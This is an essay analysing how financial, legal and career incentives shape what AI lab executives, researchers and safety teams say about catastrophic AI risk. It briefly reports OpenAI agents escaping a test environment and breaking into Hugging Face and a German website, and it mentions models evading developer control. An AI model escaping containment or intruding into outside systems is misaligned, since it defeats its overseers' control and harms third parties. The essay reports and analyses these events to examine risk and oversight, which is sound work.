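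An estimate of the probability of catastrophe is an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue if the speaker did not actually hold the opinion, or if it misled them by leaving out important facts about its basis. Liability therefore depends mostly on what the speaker privately believed. An executive who put the risk at 2% in a disclosure to investors while telling friends it was 20% could be liable, but one who had convinced himself it was 2% would be fairly safe. This gives lawyers a strong reason to keep numbers out of the disclosure and write that AI "could" cause a catastrophe.

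Overstating a danger rarely leads to a claim under section 11, because investors find it hard to argue that a company misled them about a risk it disclosed. SEC rules require companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and discourage generic ones, but lawyers have more to fear from leaving a risk out. The pressure to list risks is greater in an initial public offering, because statements made in connection with one are excluded from a safe harbour Congress created in 1995. The safe harbour protects many forward-looking statements by public companies if they come with meaningful cautions, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine, under which judges may dismiss a claim if the document contained specific enough warnings about the prediction in question, so its lawyers write a warning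 for every problem they can think of.

These warnings also describe danger as it affects shareholders. Boston 25 News reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke sweeping regulation and hurt Anthropic's business. CBS News reports the company's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Neither warning gives a probability, and both would belong in the document whether Anthropic thought the chance was 1% or 30%.

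Long lists of warnings don't protect a company that describes a past event as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, because its filings had warned that security problems might occur when, the investors alleged, it already knew of one. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that wrote that its agents "may" escape a test environment after they had done so. This is probably the most useful discipline that securities law imposes, because people can check whether an incident happened.

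US law also restricts what executives may say outside the prospectus. A company may not offer shares before it files a registration statement, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks this rule, buyers can demand their money back for a year, and the SEC can delay the listing. A *Playboy* interview with Google's founders appeared shortly before the company went public in 2004, and Google had to reprint it in the prospectus, which exposed the company to section 11 claims over what they had said. A company preparing its first listing can keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, but that exemption does not cover forecasts. So an executive may stop discussing risk before a listing on a lawyer's advice, without any change of view. If warnings worked as advertising for the shares, as critics believe, lawyers should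 have worried about those too.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to public statements more generally. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harms far smaller than extinction. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

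The ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, unlike section 11 in practice. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the ban applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a single violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A p(doom) figure for superintelligence that might be built in 2030 probably falls outside the ban, because the ban concerns the developer's own models. The law therefore matters more for claims such as "our safeguards work" than for an executive's estimate of the probability of human extinction.

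The SEC's general anti-fraud rule also bars private companies from misleading investors when they sell shares, but plaintiffs must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. In the model, k is highest in a prospectus, lower in a fundraising meeting, and lowest on a podcast.

### OpenAI's tone from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's long public record makes it a good case for testing which of these pressures matters most. Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 warning by Altman about superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only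 after the psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. So even when he was asking for regulation, he didn't volunteer his most alarming view. He also told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for an executive, although his position and reputation depended on its success.

By 2024 Altman sounded much more relaxed. In August, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, published the following month, did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to the labour market. In October, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a heavy-handed system of government approval before release would be "disastrous".

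Altman's tone changed again in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month he said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could protect itself. In September OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* on its site, an essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution". He said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Three days later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules.

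| Date | White House attitude to AI rules | Recent incidents at OpenAI | What OpenAI's leaders asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Interested | Minor: a bug exposed some users' data | Licences for the most capable models |
| September 2024 | Interested | None comparable to 2026 | Had just opposed California's bill |
| May 2025 | Hostile | Minor: withdrew an update that flattered users | Light regulation, no prior approval |
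| September 2026 | Hostile | Severe: agents broke into outside systems | Mandatory testing, outside assessment and incident reports |

The political climate explains part of this record. By the time Altman testified in May 2025, the Trump administration had revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Altman's testimony fit that climate. But OpenAI's tone began to soften before the 2024 election, while the White House was still open to regulation, so the change of president can't have caused it. Pressure from investors and from a specific bill fits the timing better. The warnings of September 2026 went against the White House's position, and Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But the warnings were in line with calls for action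 from members of both parties in Congress.

Incidents better explain the change in 2026. Altman called the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint, and OKDiario quotes him as saying it was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. When OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, it said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Pachocki likewise based his expectation of continued rapid progress on internal results, which outsiders can't check. But capabilities also grew quickly between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's tone became milder, so growing capabilities can't explain the whole record.

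An incident is itself evidence, so it is hard to tell whether executives are responding to evidence or to embarrassment. If they are responding to evidence, their tone should change when the company learns of the incident, and if they are responding to embarrassment, it should change when the public does. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026, and that company officials had known about it for weeks but kept it quiet. The call for mandatory rules came after Reuters had reported that the agents' activity was wider than OpenAI had disclosed. That suggests that publicity mattered, but it is only one case, and a policy paper endorsing four separate bills was probably in preparation before the report appeared.

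Altman's answers also varied with the question. About a week before Pachocki's essay, he told Bloomberg TV that the industry had not done enough to communicate AI's potential benefits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. On 14 September, he wrote in posts that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). All of these remarks could be sincere, because an executive can believe both that the benefits are large and that the pace is too fast, and still choose which to mention first.

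*Fortune* asked Altman about the best-known estimate, a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies must act to avoid taking that risk. According to Mint, he also said that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and would not do so. Someone who can't estimate a probability can't know that it is below 10%, though he may have meant only that no single decision by OpenAI had carried such a risk. Either way, he expressed concern and offered reassurance without giving a figure that anyone could later compare with his private estimate.

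The same interview shows why statements that seem to cost a company money need checking. Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public, and he ruled out a listing in 2026. OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after shares in the newly listed SpaceX had tumbled, and *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) describes Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. He may have had both reasons, but the delay is poor evidence of his sincerity because he had a commercial motive for it before he gave the safety one. Anthropic, whose chief executive was issuing similar warnings, carried on with its own listing.

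Pausing work is better evidence of sincere concern, because it slows a company down in a race. In August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks. Brockman later said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman and Brockman were still warning about loss of control in November, after the first wave of headlines had passed. The pauses also had a business case, since another escape would have frightened customers and lawmakers, but they are hard to explain as pure marketing.

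OpenAI's demands were also milder than its language. In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could refuse or withdraw licences. In 2026 the company asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reports, but not licensing.

A prospectus would allow a direct comparison between what OpenAI's executives tell the press and what they sign under section 11. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC in June 2026 and said it had not decided on timing. The company can keep the draft confidential until 15 days before it begins marketing the shares to investors. Brockman said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027. Altman has already told *Fortune* that he would be happy to stand up in front of investors and announce a decision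 "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. Whatever he intended, investors who buy shares after that statement will find it harder to complain that they were not warned.

### What executives say in private

Coxon's claim that executives voice more fear in private than in public has some support from people who still work in the industry. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned. It also reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months. This is still hearsay, and people with a public position to defend have reason to shape what they tell a journalist. Documents are better evidence, and an unusual number of OpenAI's have become public without its consent.

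Early emails between OpenAI's founders suggest that their fears about AI were sincere. Many of the emails became public through *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder who left and now runs a competitor, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher there, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create "an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They told Musk that his own demand for control carried the same danger. They were bargaining with him at the time, so the email served a negotiating purpose, but none of them was trying to impress investors or the public.

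Another email shows how recruitment can influence a lab's public position. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would be right to become less open as it got closer to building AI, partly because someone unscrupulous might use its science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's suit. The executives privately saw a danger in openness but promoted it anyway, partly to attract staff, though this concerned company policy rather than an estimate of risk.

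Brockman's private notes about OpenAI's structure, written in November 2017, became public before the trial in 2026. He wrote that the founders should not claim to be committed to a nonprofit, because the claim would have been a lie if they converted to a for-profit company a few months later. He also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. The notes show that Brockman was aware of the gap between a public commitment and a private plan and worried about it, but we can't learn from them how risky he privately thought AI was.

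The New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, the central safety allegation is that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to commitments he championed in public. Sutskever and Amodei both later founded competing companies, but they wrote the memos and notes while they were still colleagues at OpenAI, when they had less to gain from damaging it.

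In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's case, Sutskever discussed his memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to his executives. He testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. One allegation, reported by the journalist Keach Hagey in 2025, is that Altman told Murati the legal department did not think a new model needed review by the company's safety board, but when Murati checked, the top lawyer had not said so. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety had not driven the board's decision to dismiss him in 2023.

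Lobbying papers are another kind of private statement. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to European officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" under the EU's planned AI law. *Time* reported this in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licences. The two positions are compatible, since GPT-3 was a weak model and the licences were for much stronger ones. But each was the less expensive position for OpenAI at the time, because the company was trying to keep an existing product out of a strict category, while Altman's testimony supported strict rules for products that mostly didn't exist yet.

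These documents contain no case of an executive who privately thought the danger small while publicly calling it large. In private, the founders sounded at least as worried about how dangerous advanced AI could be as they did in public. The alleged gaps mostly concern what the company was doing about the danger, such as its reviews, commitments and structure. The documents are a skewed sample, because litigants and journalists chose them to embarrass someone, and they come from one company. But people looking for evidence of hype would have been glad to publish any they found.

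### How many technology leaders warn of catastrophe

Warning about extinction does not seem to be good business for the technology industry in general. If it were, the industry's richest executives should be doing it, and a rough count suggests they generally are not. At the end of 2024 the heads of eight of the world's most valuable technology companies had taken the following positions.

Three executives dismissed worries about advanced AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and later said he still thought such risks were remote from the systems companies were about to build. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile.

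Three more had avoided the subject. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction in a television interview, called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote enthusiastically to shareholders about generative AI without mentioning the risk, and C. C. Wei of the chipmaker TSMC seems to have made no public statement about it. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told CBS in 2023 that the downside was humanity possibly losing control of the technology, a real concession, although he did not dwell on it. Only Musk, who runs Tesla, had repeatedly and explicitly warned that AI could destroy humanity.

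One in eight, or two in eight if Pichai counts, is a small share. The count is crude, because a throwaway line gets the same weight as a considered view, and an executive who isn't worried looks the same as one whose lawyers have told him to keep quiet. Still, it contradicts the idea that big technology companies as a group have promoted doom to sell products or attract favourable rules. Most of their leaders have not promoted it, as one would expect of people with large existing businesses to protect.

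The many incidents of summer 2026 changed the count only a little. Nadella welcomed a "deliberate pace" for the sake of alignment, according to Exame. Huang announced that AGI had arrived when OpenAI released Astra, but his remark, as quoted in the Straits Times, expressed no alarm. Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He had earlier treated the fear as hysteria, and now used Meta's caution as an argument against collective limits. That argument suits Meta, which is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a pact to slow down would tend to preserve their lead.

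The count doesn't rule out that the heads of the specialist labs inflate the risk, because their incentives differ from those at Nvidia and Meta. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose sales in any slowdown, and Meta earns its money from advertising. A lab whose main asset is the most capable model has more to gain if people find capability frightening, and it depends more on recruits who care about safety. But worried people were also more likely to found such labs, so a selection effect could produce the same pattern.

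Amodei and Musk are the most prominent exceptions to the general calm, and neither fits the marketing theory neatly. Amodei called for slower progress shortly before his company sold shares to the public, when talk of a slowdown was most likely to cost it money. Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That looks self-interested, because he incorporated xAI the same month and it would have benefited if the leaders had stopped. But in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have bound xAI too and which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. He was also suing OpenAI by then, so his warnings about that company deserve more skepticism than his warnings about AI in general.

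## Capabilities researchers: shares, careers and the cost of a slowdown

Capabilities researchers rarely address investors or legislators, so they don't have to satisfy audiences with conflicting demands, as executives do. People who think these researchers understate risk usually argue that all their interests encourage it. They say that most of the researchers' pay comes in shares, which would lose value if development slowed, that their standing depends on making models stronger, and that it is unpleasant to believe one's own work could kill people. Each premise has some truth, but some of the same interests can also make a researcher sound more alarmed.

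### What the shares are worth

OpenAI gave its staff stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, when it had about 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that some of its top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI's stock pay equaled 46% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 15% at Google before it went public, according to TechSpot. The $1.5 million average includes sales and support staff, and the labs don't publish separate figures for the researchers who train models.

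Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to turn some of this into cash before any public listing.

| Share sale | Total | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | Company valued at $157 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at $500 billion |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion |

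The OpenAI totals come from Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), and the Anthropic total comes from International Business Times. More than 600 current and former employees took part in OpenAI's 2025 sale and received an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. OpenAI made staff wait two years before selling.

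Staff who waited have done better than staff who sold. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, so an employee who sold at $25.91 in April received less than a third of that price. Of the $98.2 billion paper gain on Anthropic's options in June, $50.1 billion had vested. People who leave normally forfeit unvested options, so resigning in protest is expensive.

Most Anthropic employees will soon have little control over when they sell their shares. After two early selling windows, they must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many must wait 60 days before the first sale. A researcher who reads alarming test results therefore can't sell right away, and outsiders can't treat staff share sales as a sign of what staff privately believe.

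A slowdown would cost these shareholders more if their lab slowed down alone, because its customers could move to a competitor. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a business built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of creating its successors, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. If every lab had to slow down, staff at the leading labs would lose less, though Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.

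The larger weakness in the argument about shares is that one researcher's opinion barely affects the price. Suppose a researcher holds $10 million of Anthropic stock, and her public warning lowers the company's value by one part in a million. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company would lose $1.5 million in market value, probably more than a post by a little-known employee could cause, and she would lose $10. She therefore has almost no financial reason to choose her words carefully, unlike a chief executive, whose words can move the price.

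That argument applies only to strategic reporting. Her shares could still make it more comfortable to believe that the work is safe, whether or not anyone hears her opinion. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, the form of pay did not change private beliefs, but the stakes were tiny, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

### Shares that staff have promised to give away

Some employees have committed shares to charity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Anthropic's Class E employee shares carry votes on special matters but no right to any money. thezvi reports that staff hold these almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who promises to give away stock keeps some say over the company. Some people who sold OpenAI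 shares put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity and give the donor a tax deduction.

A pledge to donate shares removes most of the motive to get rich, but the donor still wants the price to rise because a higher price means a larger gift. A donor who plans to fund AI safety research may even feel more comfortable about the company's growth, since it will pay for work on the risks. Pledging shares therefore probably weakens the owners' financial interest in the company's success less than they think.

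### A slowdown could protect researchers' jobs

AI now does much of the work that these researchers used to do. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Alex Cloud, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote the following month that he was writing his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. He expects the trend to continue, possibly until AI development involves almost no human input. Researchers whose work is being automated in this way might benefit from a slowdown.

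In an invented example, a researcher earns $2 million a year in salary and new stock, and a slowdown cuts the share price by 20% but delays the automation of her job by one year. If she already holds $3 million of shares, she loses $600,000 on them and gains up to $2 million in pay. If she holds $20 million, she loses $4 million and gains the same $2 million. The break-even holding is $10 million, or less if she could easily find other work. So a slowdown could benefit recent recruits and cost veterans money, even though both train models.

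There is little sign that researchers reason this way. Those who call for a slower pace mostly write about control and safety, and someone with $10 million has little need to protect a salary. But critics who infer a researcher's bias from her job title assume they know whether she would gain or lose from a slowdown, and for many newer staff they may have it backwards.

### Reputation and discomfort

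Researchers earn respect by making models better, and some admit to mixed feelings about it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that he used to wish it were easier to find big training wins, and that he now "kind of" wished it were harder. If the pursuit of status made people play down danger, the effect should be strongest among junior researchers, who still have reputations to build, while senior researchers would risk less by sounding worried. Samuel Marks's remark that more senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned would fit this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that senior people see more of the evidence.

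The premise about discomfort comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their beliefs to fit what they have done. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students who got $1 needed to believe that what they said was not quite a lie. If that is right, very high pay could reduce the pressure on researchers to persuade themselves that their work is safe, because the money already explains why they do it. Support for the theory has weakened, however, since 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in 2024 and did not find the main effect the theory predicts.

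People can also relieve the discomfort without lowering their estimate of the risk. The most common way is to believe that someone else would build the technology anyway. Swante Scholz wrote in July 2026, while still working at Google, that he worried the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Believing that others would build the technology anyway lets researchers keep their jobs while still thinking the risk is high, so it may be the belief most worth checking for bias.

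### The interest in sounding powerful

Investors like capability and dislike the prospect of a slowdown, so owning shares should push a researcher to estimate a higher probability that someone builds superintelligence soon and a lower probability of doom if they do.

Consider again the person who puts the first part at 50% and the second at 20%, for a total of 10%. If working at a lab raised the first to 70% and lowered the second to 15%, the total would be 10.5%. Both parts would have moved a long way, but comparing only the totals would show almost no distortion. A fair test would therefore need separate estimates of the two parts from researchers. Events will also settle the first part sooner than the second.

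Many warnings from inside the labs contain a claim about capability that would please an investor. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote in July 2026 that frontier labs were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring unprecedented risks. Meta is trying to persuade investors that its spending on AI will pay off. Zhao may be right, and he probably believes what he wrote, but Meta benefits from the claim about capability whatever happens with the risks.

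### Agreements that kept staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which normally belongs to the employee outright. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its share sales, and private stock is of little use to someone who can't sell it. Under these terms, a warning that might cost a researcher $10 through the share price could have cost her all her equity.

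Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had already refused to sign. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

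In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They wanted companies to end non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and stop retaliating against staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

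California's SB 53, which also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, now prohibits the largest developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a safety team, so most people who train models fall outside it. It also doesn't protect anyone who takes a concern straight to a newspaper. A researcher who simply thinks that future superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone would struggle to show a specific danger.

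Ordinary confidentiality rules also remain, so a researcher whose estimate rests on unreleased results can't cite those results. She would have to publish a number without her best reasons for it, and may prefer to say nothing. Google DeepMind reportedly binds some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months on full salary, which keeps them financially tied to the company for up to a year after they stop work.

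For all these reasons, outsiders learn little from a researcher's silence. Suppose half of a lab's researchers privately think the risk is serious, one in twenty of those says so in public, and everyone else stays silent. An outsider who meets a silent researcher should then lower their estimate of the chance that she is worried from 50% to about 49%. Silence would be informative only if worried people usually spoke up, and the history of these agreements suggests they didn't.

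### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Far more staff spoke out in July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It had 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026) and later reached 1,386.

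The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that there was a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not mention extinction, give a probability or ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

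The signatories were a small minority of staff at every company. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the first evening's signatures with LinkedIn employee counts, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
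| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Anthropic reported 5,300 employees two months later, so LinkedIn overstates its size. The letter lists people only as Google employees, and at least one works in Google's cloud business, so the DeepMind share is probably too high. Sixty-two people from Meta signed. The denominators don't separate researchers from the recruiters, lawyers and sales staff who also signed.

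The list of signatories can't show whether capabilities researchers signed more or less readily than safety staff, because it includes too few informative job titles. In the copy that akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, roughly two dozen titles refer to training models and about 40 to safety or alignment. Most people gave no title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which at these companies can mean almost anything. Nicholas Joseph signed under that title, and it is clear only from his comment that he leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude.

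Signing the letter carried little risk for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied most of the names, because they were agreeing with their employers. Both companies endorsed the letter, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it. At Anthropic, refusing may have been more awkward than signing. The request also fits shareholders' interests, since it would bind competitors too and costs shareholders nothing until governments act. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse, but others may have doubted that the endorsement would protect them.

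Lab staff have also signed letters that were riskier for them. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI called for limits on military uses of AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI early on, some of them anonymous. The total later came close to 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That is well above the 521 people from the same two companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, though the counts come from different stages. Risk alone evidently doesn't determine how many people sign. Staff may have felt more strongly about weapons and surveillance than about the pace of research, or found the demand more concrete.

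A signature on "Pacing the Frontier" also can't be read as a risk estimate. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree with each other, and their comments confirm this. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to build better AI would run away like a nuclear chain reaction. Other signatories include Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, and Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had also signed the 2024 letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would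 have attracted fewer people.

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories added public comments, which are better evidence of what researchers think because the writers went beyond wording that their employers had approved. Joseph wrote cautiously that models do more of his team's work every month, that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society", and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. OpenAI had endorsed only tools for a slowdown that might become necessary one day. Clyde asked for more under his own name and job title, although his shares and reputation both depend on stronger models. But comments like his can't show how common such fear is among the people who train the models, because colleagues who thought the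 danger exaggerated had no reason to comment.

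## Safety teams: headcount, influence and the duty to clear models

A company funds alignment research mainly because its managers believe its models could become dangerous, whereas customers will pay for a stronger model whatever they think about human extinction. If the danger came to look small, the safety team would be among the first to lose staff and computing power, and its leaders would have less say over when a model goes on sale. Managers also ask the safety team how large the danger is, so the team helps set the estimate on which its own budget depends.

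### The argument from budgets

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked at the US Defense Department, described a similar arrangement in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that the head of a government bureau gets more pay, prestige and power from a bigger budget, and so asks for the biggest one the legislature will grant. The legislature can't easily refuse, because the bureau is usually the only supplier of its service and knows the costs far better than anyone else.

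Suppose, using invented numbers, that each safety researcher at an AI lab costs $6 million a year, mostly for computing, and that the nth researcher is worth 10 − 0.08n million dollars a year to the company. Management would stop hiring at 50 researchers, because one more would be worth no more than she costs. The head of the team could instead offer a choice between 100 researchers and none. A hundred would be worth roughly $600 million in total, the same as their cost, so management would only just accept. In Niskanen's model, a bureau that can make offers like this grows to as much as twice the size its sponsor would choose with full information.

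A lab's managers know what chips and salaries cost, so the safety team can't easily mislead them about that, but they know much less about the risk. If the value of each researcher is proportional to the risk, and the team persuades management that the risk is 50% larger, management hires, for example, 75 people instead of 50. If the team reports that the risk is 40% smaller than thought, even the first researcher is no longer worth her cost, and management hires nobody. An honest report of good news would then eliminate the team, which is the best reason to suspect that good news reaches management slowly.

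Later research on government gave the theory less support. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer interesting work close to power to running a large department. Niskanen himself came to think that bureaucrats care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend freely. For a lab's safety team, that part is computing time for experiments it chooses, so disputes over chips are probably a better guide to its influence than its headcount.

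Members of the effective altruism movement, which paid for much of the early work on AI safety, debated these incentives in 2023. Critics argued that safety researchers' job security and standing depend entirely on the risk being high, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to enter the field. Defenders answered that anyone who wanted to be rich or famous could find many better careers, and that skilled people have little reason to fear for their jobs in a field short of staff. Some thought status was a more plausible motive. Defenders also objected that the same kind of argument could be made about everyone, since AI developers profit from playing the risk down, and one could accuse people who study climate change or nuclear war of exaggerating those risks.

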